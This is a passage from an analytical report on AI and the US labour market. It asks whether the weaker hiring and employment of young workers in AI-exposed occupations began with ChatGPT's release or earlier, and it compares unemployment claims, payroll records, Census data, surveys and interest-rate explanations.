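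$$\text{risk} = \frac{4u}{4u + e}$$

Here $u$ is the number of claimants in one week of the month and $e$ is the number of people employed in the group. With 10 claimants for every 1,000 people employed, risk is 40/1,040, or 3.8%. The factor of 4 converts the weekly count to a monthly one. It probably overstates how many different people claim in a month, because many claim for several weeks in a row, but it raises the risk by nearly the same proportion every month, so it hardly affects timing.

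Exposed occupations normally have fewer unemployment claimants. The risk of claiming is typically 20% to 80% lower in an occupation group where every task is exposed than in one with no exposed tasks. This gap widened in 2020–21, then shrank quickly from early 2022 and had vanished in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The narrowing remains after seasonal adjustment.

Risk reached a low point in early 2022 in every fifth of exposure. In the most exposed fifths, it began to climb well before the November launch and levelled off afterwards.

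The averages for individual groups, in per cent, give a sense of scale:

| Occupation group | Exposure | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
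| Legal | 0.49 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Arts and entertainment | 0.47 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Production | 0.13 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Between 2022 and 2023–25, risk rose by 87% in computer and mathematical jobs and by 5% in construction. But 2022 was an unusually good year for nearly everyone, so much of the rise is a return to normal. Risk in 2023–25 was higher than in 2015–19 in only three of the 22 groups: computer and mathematical (by 19%), legal, and arts and entertainment (by about 7% each). All three are among the more exposed groups, and they include programmers, paralegals, writers and designers, whose work chatbots and image generators plausibly affect most. In most other exposed groups, risk was somewhat below its 2015–19 level, while in construction and production it was more than a fifth below. Exposed occupations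 therefore lost ground relative to the others, mostly because their risk fell less from its 2015–19 level.

Frank and colleagues also find that the Federal Reserve's interest rate tracks the narrowing so closely that the launch adds almost nothing to the explanation.

### What the break test found

The same team ran the break search described earlier on the monthly series for each fifth, without telling it when ChatGPT came out. It found these dates:

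| Fifth by exposure | Before the pandemic | 2020 to 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | May 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | none |
| Second | April 2016, September 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | none |
| Middle | September 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | June 2023 |
| Fourth | March 2018 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | April 2023 |
| Highest | April 2018 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | April 2023 |

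Frank and colleagues take this as further support for a turn in early 2022. The support is thinner than it seems, for three reasons.

The April 2022 break appears in every fifth of occupations ranked by exposure, including the one with construction workers, so it can't mark the start of something that affected only exposed occupations.

The spacing of the breaks is also suspicious. Breaks had to be at least twelve months apart, so after the one in April 2020, when the pandemic arrived, the next could come no earlier than April 2021 and the one after that no earlier than April 2022. All five fifths have breaks in exactly those months, and the top two have another in April 2023, again the earliest month allowed. The twelve-month rule probably determined these dates, at least in part.

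Each break marks a shift in average risk, which can be up or down. Risk was still falling from its pandemic highs during 2021, so the April 2022 break may be a step down to that year's low levels rather than the start of a rise. The 2023 break is probably a step up, because average risk was higher in 2023–25 than in 2022 in all of the most exposed groups. The team point out that risk was flat or falling after the 2023 break, which is compatible with a higher average.

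If that reading is right, the only upward break in these years comes a few months after ChatGPT's release, and only in the more exposed fifths. This timing supports the AI explanation less than it seems to, because the best-fitting step comes after the start of a gradual rise, so a step in spring 2023 is also consistent with a rise that began in 2022. The quarter-by-quarter gap between exposed and unexposed groups, which the break search did not examine, is better evidence for a start in early 2022.

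### Gaps in the claims data

There are only 22 groups, and some combine occupations with very different exposure. The arts and entertainment group has an average exposure of 0.47, but it includes athletes (0.00) and dancers (0.04) along with writers, so the group's figures would dilute an effect on writers alone. The averages also weight every detailed occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

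The states' records also have gaps. California reported no claimants in computer and mathematical occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025, which is surely a reporting failure. Delaware reported none in most occupational groups for the whole period. Frank and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four states responsible for most of the gaps, and the rise still began before the launch.

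In a few states, including California and Washington, risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after the launch, and the team accept that timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI there. Though few states are involved, the exception matters because California and Washington are home to much of the American software industry. California's figures cover only the few months it reported.

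The levelling-off after 2022 is also uncertain, because people who exhaust their benefits stop counting as claimants even if they still have no job. If job searches grew longer, the unemployment risk measured from claims could level off while more people stayed out of work.

### Graduates' first jobs

To cover new graduates, whom the claims mostly miss, Frank and colleagues turned to more than ten million LinkedIn profiles from the data firm Revelio Labs. They asked whether each graduating class got its usual share of the most exposed tenth of jobs. For class $g$ in month $t$ after graduation:

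$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{share of new exposed jobs} - \text{share of all new jobs}}{\text{share of all new jobs}}$$

If the class of 2022 filled 10% of all first jobs that began in a given month but only 9% of the most exposed ones, its gap would be −10%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. They took more than their share of exposed jobs in each of the first four months, and the advantage faded about six months after May of their graduation year. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in their first few months and again about a year after graduating. For both classes, the shortfall was statistically significant in the months before ChatGPT's launch as well as after it, and changed little at the launch. There was no such shortfall in the least exposed tenth of jobs.

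The class of 2021 began looking for work a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and before postings in exposed occupations peaked. This timing makes the class's shortfall hard to blame on ChatGPT and suggests that the measure picks up something besides weak demand. One possibility is competition, since a class's share falls if other people take more of the jobs, even when firms hire as many new graduates as before. Recent classes took less than their share of well-paid jobs as well as AI-exposed ones, and the pattern across pay levels was, if anything, clearer than the one across exposure levels.

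The team also measured how long 2.7 million people who graduated between 2017 and 2024 took to find their first job. In every class up to 2022, graduates who went into fully exposed jobs found them 0.4 to 1.0 months faster than classmates who went into unexposed jobs. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, the first to graduate after ChatGPT's release, they took about half a month longer. Of the team's analyses, this one initially looked like the strongest evidence that AI had hurt hiring.

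The flip came from differences in how long the researchers could follow each class. The records of job starts end in December 2024. They cover the classes up to 2021 for the study's full three-year window, but the class of 2022 for only about 31 months, the class of 2023 for about 19 and the class of 2024 for about seven. A graduate who takes two years to find a job therefore counts in the class of 2019 but not in the class of 2023. Leaving out these slow searches can distort the comparison if they are more common in one type of job than the other.

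When the team counted only jobs that began within twelve months of graduation, for every class, the flip disappeared:

| Class | Difference in search time for a fully exposed job, in months |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | −0.11 to −0.15 |
| 2020 | −0.31 |
| 2021 | −0.28 |
| 2022 | −0.59 |
| 2023 | −0.11 |

The class of 2024 needs a six-month window, and there is no significant difference within it. Shorter windows shrink all the differences, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

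The remaining advantage was unusually large in 2020–22 and returned to its earlier size for the class of 2023. That drop came after ChatGPT's release, but it also followed three exceptional years, so it doesn't point to any particular cause. The measure would also miss the most worrying effect of AI, because it classifies people by the job they got. Someone who trained as a programmer, couldn't find programming work and took a job in a shop counts as a graduate who entered unexposed work.

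### Do postings still mean hiring?

Language models have reduced the time it takes employers to write a job post. Wiles and Horton (2024) measured the effects of this change in *More, but Worse*. In June and July 2023, a large online labour market randomly selected some of about 182,000 newly registered employers to have the option of an AI-written first draft of their job post. About three quarters of those with the option used it.

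In the latest version of *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) report that employers with the option to write posts with AI were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but made no more hires. According to MIT Sloan, posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, partly because the tool attracted what Wiles calls "employers with no real interest in hiring". The posts were also more generic, which may have made it harder to find a good match.

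If the same thing happened across the economy, postings would overstate hiring from 2023 onwards. With 19% more posts for the same number of hires, each post corresponds to 16% fewer hires. If employers of office workers adopted AI for drafting posts faster than employers of builders, the postings gap between exposed and other jobs could have stayed the same after 2023 while the hiring gap kept growing.

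The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary recruitment. The experiment involved first-time users of a freelance platform, and only a quarter of them normally finish the post they start. Employers who had posted there before published 92% of the posts they began, so finishing every post would raise the number they published by only about 9%. The possible increase may be even smaller at large firms, whose recruiters post jobs routinely.

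This distortion may affect later data, but whatever its size, it can't explain a decline that began in 2021 or early 2022, because hardly any employers were using language models to write adverts then.

### An early fall and a later effect

Most of this evidence counts against the claim that ChatGPT's release started the decline in exposed occupations. It is much less informative about whether AI added to the decline afterwards. Frank and colleagues argue that AI probably didn't, at least until late 2025, because risk levelled off when it should have kept rising as the tools spread, even if some firms had cut hiring early in anticipation of AI. The gap in American postings also stayed flat after 2023, which supports their argument.

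Both arguments assume that whatever caused the early fall kept its full effect. Suppose that some other shock had cut exposed postings by 20% relative to the rest by 2023, and that half of this loss had reversed by 2025. If AI had meanwhile removed 11%, the gap would have stayed at 20%. A flat gap therefore rules out a later effect of AI only if exposed occupations would not otherwise have recovered. Nobody can tell this from postings alone, because it depends on what the first shock was.

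The gap in employment can also keep growing while the gap in postings stays flat, because a single lasting cut in hiring takes years to show up fully in headcounts. This may partly explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an employment shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs that had reached 19% by June 2026 and was still widening. It can't fully explain it, because in their data older workers in the same occupations have no comparable shortfall, while junior and senior postings fell together.

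Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who suspect AI has reduced young people's employment, now write in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the first declines were probably due at least partly to something else. When they control for changes that affect whole firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, two years after postings in exposed occupations peaked. The claims and postings data for later years can neither confirm nor rule out this decline.

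## When did hiring and employment of young workers diverge?

The best-known evidence that AI has hurt young workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published three versions of their study of these records since August 2025, and the size of the effect and its apparent starting date have changed between versions. Other US data mostly also show fewer young people starting work in occupations exposed to AI, but differ on when this began. In Census Bureau records, hiring drops as soon as ChatGPT appears, while in household surveys it drops in late 2023 or 2024.

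### Three versions of the payroll study

The ADP sample includes 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 every month. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey, reaches only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, so its figures for young workers in particular occupations are very noisy.

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to those in the least exposed, using data up to July. In November, with two more months of data, they put the fall at 16%. Both figures came from an event study with firm-by-time fixed effects, which compares exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm.

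Both figures seem slightly too high. The text of the November version gives the estimate as a fall of 15 log points, which is 14%, because $e^{-0.15} = 0.86$. (A rise of 15 log points would be 16%.) The August estimate was a fall of 11.7 log points, or 11%.

The version of August 2026, with data up to June, leads with a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and had grown by about 10% in the other three:

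$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} = 1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

Employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment in the other jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in eleven months, not the 6 points between the headline figures of 13% and 19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer this measure because it needs no statistical model, but it still depends on choices such as the base month, November 2022, and how to treat the roughly 30% of workers who have no recorded job title. The 2026 version fills in a missing title from the worker's earlier records or, failing that, from later ones. With this method, young employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs has fallen by 12% since November 2022. The fall is 7% if only earlier records are used and 8% if workers without titles are left out. The least exposed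 jobs grew under all three methods, so the treatment of missing titles affects the size of the divergence but not whether there is one.

Nearly half of the difference between the more and less exposed groups comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Among health aides, for example, employment of young workers grew faster than that of older workers. If demand for care rose for reasons unrelated to AI, the difference would widen even without any harm to exposed occupations.

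### What happened to the firm-level estimates

The team also re-estimated the original firm-level model on the new data. The table shows the change for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth, in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small.

| Data and sample | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| To July 2025, firms with at least 10 workers in this age group | −10.5 | −11.7 |
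| To June 2026, same rule | −12.8 | −5.3 (not significant) |
| To June 2026, as many firms as the method allows | −11.3 | −6.8 |

With the original rule and eleven more months of data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, partly because job titles were better matched to occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes the firm-level estimates as still pointing in the same direction but "more sensitive to specification choices".

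The firm-level estimates are the ones that rule out a whole class of other explanations, and they are now about a third to two thirds as large as the headline figure of 19%. If AI were the main cause, one would also expect the most exposed fifth to lose the most, but within firms that group no longer does. However, the firm-level model would miss any effect of AI that led a firm to hire fewer people of every kind.

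### Who lost ground

The fall is largely confined to the youngest workers. The next table shows how employment changed, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026 relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has served since 2018. The comparison has no firm-level controls.

| Age | Middle fifth | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −1.3 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
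| 26–30 | +2.5 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | +1.7 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +5.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.3 | +1.5 | −0.9 |

Among the youngest workers, employment drops sharply between the middle fifth of exposure and the next fifth up, and changes little above that. This looks more like a divide between two kinds of work, roughly office jobs and the rest, than a loss that grows steadily with exposure.

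Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers to check whether the divergence reflects a slump in demand for what exposed occupations produce. Such a slump should hurt workers of every age, but these figures show no loss among the over-35s. However, a general hiring slowdown also hits the youngest group first, and it could hit exposed jobs hardest, since those jobs more often need a degree and more of their workers start at 22 or later. The team reply that they see a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds, though those figures are noisier, and in occupations where few workers have degrees.

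The smaller losses at ages 26 to 30 may partly reflect earlier losses among the youngest workers. A person no firm hired at 23 in 2023 was missing from the employed 26–30 group by 2026. In the larger sample of firms that ADP has served since 2021, the most exposed fifth of that age group is down by 7.4 points, a statistically significant drop. If hiring of beginners stays low, the loss should continue to move into older age groups.

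Total employment diverged much less. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, against 6% in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so changes in their employment have little effect on the total.

### Fewer hires, not more exits

To see whether hiring or separations caused the fall, the researchers count a hire when someone is at a firm who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone who was there the month before no longer is. They divide each twelve-month total by the headcount at the start of the period.

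Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Separations of young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce. The divergence in employment comes from a gap in hiring rates that opened after 2022. This fits Frank and colleagues' finding that unemployment claims rose in 2022 and then levelled off.

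The two rates are linked, though. When fewer people quit, firms have fewer posts to refill, so part of a fall in hiring can come from workers choosing to stay in their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that base salaries moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs, as did starting pay for young hires. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which are large in some of the most exposed jobs, so these findings are weak evidence about total pay.

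### Jobs where people hand work to AI

The study's strongest evidence for a link with AI comes from how people use it. Its researchers compared occupations on automation (handing Claude the task), augmentation (working on it with Claude) and overall use at the same time. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1 point for those 41 and older. Augmentation had no clear association with young workers' employment and a small positive one for workers over 40.

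General explanations such as interest rates don't obviously predict this pattern. But the usage records start only in 2025, and many occupations had almost no Claude use. In the two fifths of occupations with the lowest augmentation scores, the average occupation accounted for at most 0.09% of conversations, so their scores contain little information.

One explanation for the age pattern is that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge than knowledge learned on the job, and young workers have mostly textbook knowledge. The team found slower growth for young workers in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the link was no longer significant once they controlled for the share of workers with degrees.

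Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 21% in the West and by 7% in the South. It fell by 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce. These states probably have more technology firms too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI use from other problems in that industry.

### Did the gap open with ChatGPT?

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the pattern appeared most sharply from late 2022 and early 2023. A longer series, covering firms that ADP has served since 2018, complicates this timing.

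Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. The least exposed include cleaners and dishwashers, many of whom lost work in the lockdowns. Relative employment in the most exposed fifth has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it.

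A decline of 13 points in a little under two and a half years averages about 5.4 points a year, and one of 17 points in just over three and a half years averages about 4.7. The rate may have changed within each period, but these averages give no sign that the decline sped up when ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a rebound from the pandemic should have stopped once the old gap returned, yet the decline continued for more than three years, even as interest rates levelled off and then fell. This is a good argument against a simple rebound, but a weaker one against slow changes that began in the pandemic and never reversed. The team themselves name remote work and disrupted schooling as possible changes of this kind. The estimate of AI's effect depends almost entirely on whether the decline before November 2022 was a trend, which would account for all 17 points of the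 later fall if extended in a straight line, or a rebound, which would account for none of them.

Evidence of an earlier divergence also depends on how researchers measure exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores based on Claude use instead of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, they found that exposed and unexposed young workers had similar employment growth before generative AI and diverged only afterwards. This supports a divergence starting around 2023.

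In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the firm-level model dates the divergence to 2024. The raw figures for young workers begin to diverge a year or more earlier. Together, these results suggest that employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell behind in 2023 mainly because the firms that employed many of them were growing less overall, and that firms shifted away from exposed junior jobs relative to their other jobs only later.

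2024 is uncertain as an exact date. Estimates usually become statistically significant only after an effect has begun, and the 2024 estimate comes from the model whose results weakened in the August revision.

The same records give another measure, the share of new hires who are young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much lower this share was in occupations with more exposure, compared with 2019. For each standard deviation of exposure, they found these differences in percentage points:

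| 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −0.81 | −1.06 |

The 2022 figure is statistically significant, and most of that year came before ChatGPT's release. But the 2018 figure was almost as low, so 2022 was still close to the normal range. The share first fell clearly outside that range in 2023.

### An immediate drop in Census records

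US Census Bureau data, which link employers to their workers through administrative records, cover far more of the economy than one payroll company's clients. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used these data to compare industries within each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Ten quarters later, in mid-2025, employment of this age group was stable in less exposed industries but 12% lower, after adjustment, in the most exposed fifth, mainly because of the drop in hiring. The association holds in most sectors, although a few dominate the most exposed fifth.

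The hiring rate, meaning hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had fallen. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, half of whom leave each year, and it hires 50 to replace them. If it permanently cuts hiring to 44, employment eventually falls to 88, the level at which 44 workers leave each year. The hiring rate is then back at 50%, but there are 12% fewer jobs.

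Tucker's results therefore look like a single lasting cut in hiring rather than a series of cuts that grew as AI improved. If so, the employment gap should have stopped widening around 2025, but ADP's gap was still growing in mid-2026.

An immediate and lasting cut in hiring counts somewhat against the AI explanation, because firms need time to rebuild their work around a new tool. Some may have left posts empty while they tried ChatGPT, but another event around the same time could also have caused the drop. Quarterly data can't separate the effects of ChatGPT's launch from those of other events that winter.

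In a stricter comparison that adds older workers in the same industries as a further control, Tucker also found some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already changed around the start of the pandemic. Even so, job gains and replacement hires of young workers fell abruptly relative to those of older workers when ChatGPT was released. This is the clearest evidence in the American employment data for a break at the launch. Tucker measures exposure by industry rather than occupation, so a software company's receptionists count as exposed along with its programmers.

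### What household surveys show

Surveys include people who have no job, so they can show where young people come from and where they go.

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the CPS to split occupations into thirds by AI exposure. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5%. Other groups held steady or rose.

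The decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs came mainly from fewer people moving straight into those jobs from outside the workforce, as many graduates do. Layoffs didn't cause it, because young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Among young people entering the labour market, the share who found work in an exposed job within a month peaked in November 2023 and had since fallen by more than 3 percentage points. These figures are twelve-month averages, so if each covers the preceding year, the share probably began to fall around the middle of 2023.

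Atkinson and Yamco stress that the total effect is small. If every lost job had led to unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. By September 2026 the bank's economists had stronger evidence that AI was involved. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, found from millions of Texas job adverts that generative AI was changing employers' demand for labour. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concluded that generative AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

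The 2024 date comes from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, who also used the CPS. They compared the quarter of workers whose jobs Claude covers most with the 30% whose jobs it doesn't cover at all. Each month they calculated the percentage of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a new job of each type. From 2024 the two series moved apart. Starts in uncovered jobs stayed at about 2% a month, while starts in highly exposed jobs fell by about half a point. People over 25 had no such decline. (The chart in the first release had the labels for the two groups swapped, and Anthropic corrected it three days later, as TechInformed reported.)

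Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young workers started exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, which Massenkoff and McCrory describe as only just statistically significant. The average includes 2023, when little seems to have happened, so it probably understates the later drop. They dated the drop to 2024 by looking at the chart rather than by testing for a break, and the survey includes so few young people that a smaller decline in 2023 could easily have gone unnoticed. People also sometimes misreport job changes.

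Unemployment has changed much less. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise among exposed workers of any age, and for young workers the rate was flat. They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

The most recent figures come from Fairlie and Wu, who used the CPS for June, July and August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because new graduates are looking for their first jobs, so they compared summers only with other summers.

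Unemployment among young graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. Including them added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but didn't produce a significant rise in 2026 either.

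Comparing summer 2026 with earlier summers works best if AI's effect came suddenly in 2026. If the effect had been building since 2023, the earlier summers would already include part of it, and the comparison would capture only the latest increase.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing young people with and without degrees. Unemployment rose over three years for both groups, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), the general decline in job openings explains the largest share of young workers' troubles between April 2023 and December 2025. Changes in demand for AI-related jobs explain a smaller but meaningful part, particularly for new graduates.

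### Why the payroll gap is larger

Payroll and survey figures differ even when they measure the same thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP payroll sample with the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the ACS. The ACS margin of error runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so chance in the survey alone can't explain the difference.

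Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, barely changes its result. The breakdown by sector is more helpful:

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in points, ACS | Gap in points, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
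| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

In the professional, information and finance sector, ADP and the ACS nearly agree. That sector makes up a larger share of ADP's sample than of national employment, but this explains little of the disagreement. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS shares shrinks the overall gap only from about 13 points to 11. Also replacing ADP's figure for education, health and public administration with the ACS figure reduces it to about 3. This calculation is rough because exposed jobs make up different shares of each sector. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from schools, hospitals and government, where ADP's clients may be unusual. Public administration makes up only 1.5% of employment in ADP's sample.

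The survey's figure for that sector is doubtful. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, which altered respondents' weights. Without weights, the sector's positive gap falls from 24.5 points to 11.2, and the overall negative gap widens from 2.2 points to 4.7.

The agreement on professional, information and finance jobs also helps date the divergence. In those sectors it almost certainly began by 2023. A gap of more than 20 points between the 2022 and 2024 averages would be hard to produce if firms had only started cutting back in 2024, because even an almost complete hiring freeze takes time to shrink a workforce that much. The ACS estimate is imprecise, ranging from 7 to 35 points, but ADP's independent figure makes a gap near the bottom of that range less likely.

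The results also differ because people who can't get one job often take another. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 5 who would have gone into exposed occupations go into unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations now employ 95 and unexposed ones 105, so exposed employment is 9.5% below where it would be if it had kept pace with unexposed employment, although nobody is out of work. The payroll measure counts each of these 5 people twice, once as a loss in exposed occupations and once as growth in unexposed ones.

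This allows a 19% shortfall to coexist with flat unemployment. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of young employment in the ADP sample in November 2022. If they had grown by 10% like the rest, the sample would have about 12% more young workers than it does. If the same shortfall had occurred across the country and all the missing workers had been unemployed, the unemployment rate for this age group would have risen by roughly 11 points, which Fairlie and Wu could hardly have missed. Some of the missing workers must have found jobs at firms outside the sample, perhaps at small or new companies, which ADP's client list underrepresents. Others may have stayed in education. The shortfall may also be overstated, if exposed jobs would not have grown by 10% anyway.

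## Can interest rates, the pandemic boom, remote work or education explain the early decline?

Occupations with high AI exposure are mostly office jobs. Between 2020 and 2022, many of these jobs became remote, firms hired heavily and then stopped, interest rates rose, and the US changed how companies deduct software developers' pay from their taxes. The graduates who fill such jobs had also spent part of their education online. In a study that compares exposed and unexposed occupations, each of these could produce a decline that looks like an effect of AI.

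### Interest rates

When interest rates rise, firms pay more to borrow, and investors pay less for profits expected years ahead. Firms then postpone projects, and they can cancel a vacancy more easily than they can cut a job. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

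Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this affected exposed occupations most because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Young workers also suffer more in any slowdown, because fewer people quit and fewer jobs open up. LinkedIn's figures for July 2025 fit this, with entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring 18% below.

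Rising interest rates don't fit the timing of the decline neatly. Postings for exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, almost as soon as the Fed began raising rates, which left little time for higher borrowing costs to take effect unless firms acted on the increases they expected. These postings had already begun to slip relative to others before 2022, while rates were still near zero, so interest rates can't have started that earlier decline.

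Frank and colleagues tested the explanation on unemployment claims. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\log(\text{risk}_{ot}) = a\,(X_o \times R_t) + b\,(X_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{other terms}$$

where $X_o$ is an occupation group's AI exposure, $R_t$ is the Fed's rate and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after ChatGPT's launch. If they leave out the interest-rate term, the launch appears to have a large and highly significant effect. If they include it, $a$ is positive and significant, and the post-launch terms are no longer significant. Those terms then add less than 0.001 to $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model accounts for. At a policy rate of 5%, the interest-rate term alone implies most of the narrowing between exposed and unexposed groups.

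This is good evidence against using the launch as a treatment date, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The Fed kept rates near zero from March 2020 to March 2022. During those two years, office staff could work from home while many other workers lost their jobs, so exposed occupations had an unusually large advantage in claims. That advantage shrank as the economy reopened, which is also when rates rose. The coefficient $a$ may therefore partly measure the end of the pandemic. It would also pick up anything else that built up in exposed occupations during 2022 and 2023, including AI. The tiny gain in $R^2$ doesn't settle this, because a variable that closely resembles one already in the model adds little even if it is the true cause.

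To test whether interest rates could explain the decline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner (2020) of how much employment in each occupation responded over two years to past changes in monetary policy. By this measure, occupations with more AI exposure are less sensitive to interest rates, with a correlation of about −0.33. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson's team compared occupations with similar sensitivity, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 17.9 points without this control.

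This result is less decisive than it looks. The team concede that the sensitivity scores come from policy shocks before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. In a February 2026 note, they add that the scores are less detailed than the AI scores and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. If the 2022 rate increases hurt software companies that relied on investors' money, and earlier increases hadn't, the scores would not reflect that harm.

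(Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 paper in support of their own view, because it found that monetary policy hits workers in easily automated tasks hardest. Both uses can be right. In 2020 "easily automated" presumably meant routine work, which overlaps only partly with what language models do.)

The two tests give different answers partly because they use different information. Frank and colleagues use the path of interest rates over time, but they have no measure of which occupations are sensitive to rates, so they use AI exposure as a proxy. Their test overstates the effect of rates if something else hurt exposed occupations at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a measure of sensitivity to rates but don't use the path of rates, so their test understates the effect if earlier rate rises are a poor guide to this one. The outcomes also differ, since Frank and colleagues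 look at unemployment claims by people of all ages and Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at employment of young workers.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* gives a middle estimate of the effect of interest rates. Tucker measured how employment, hiring and separations in each industry respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found that industries with high AI exposure are not particularly sensitive on average. Policy shocks up to 2023 may account for up to a quarter of the 12% relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, or about 3 points. Tucker found no evidence that interest rates explain the rapid drop in hiring. The method counts only unexpected changes, so it probably leaves out some of the effect of rate increases that firms had foreseen.

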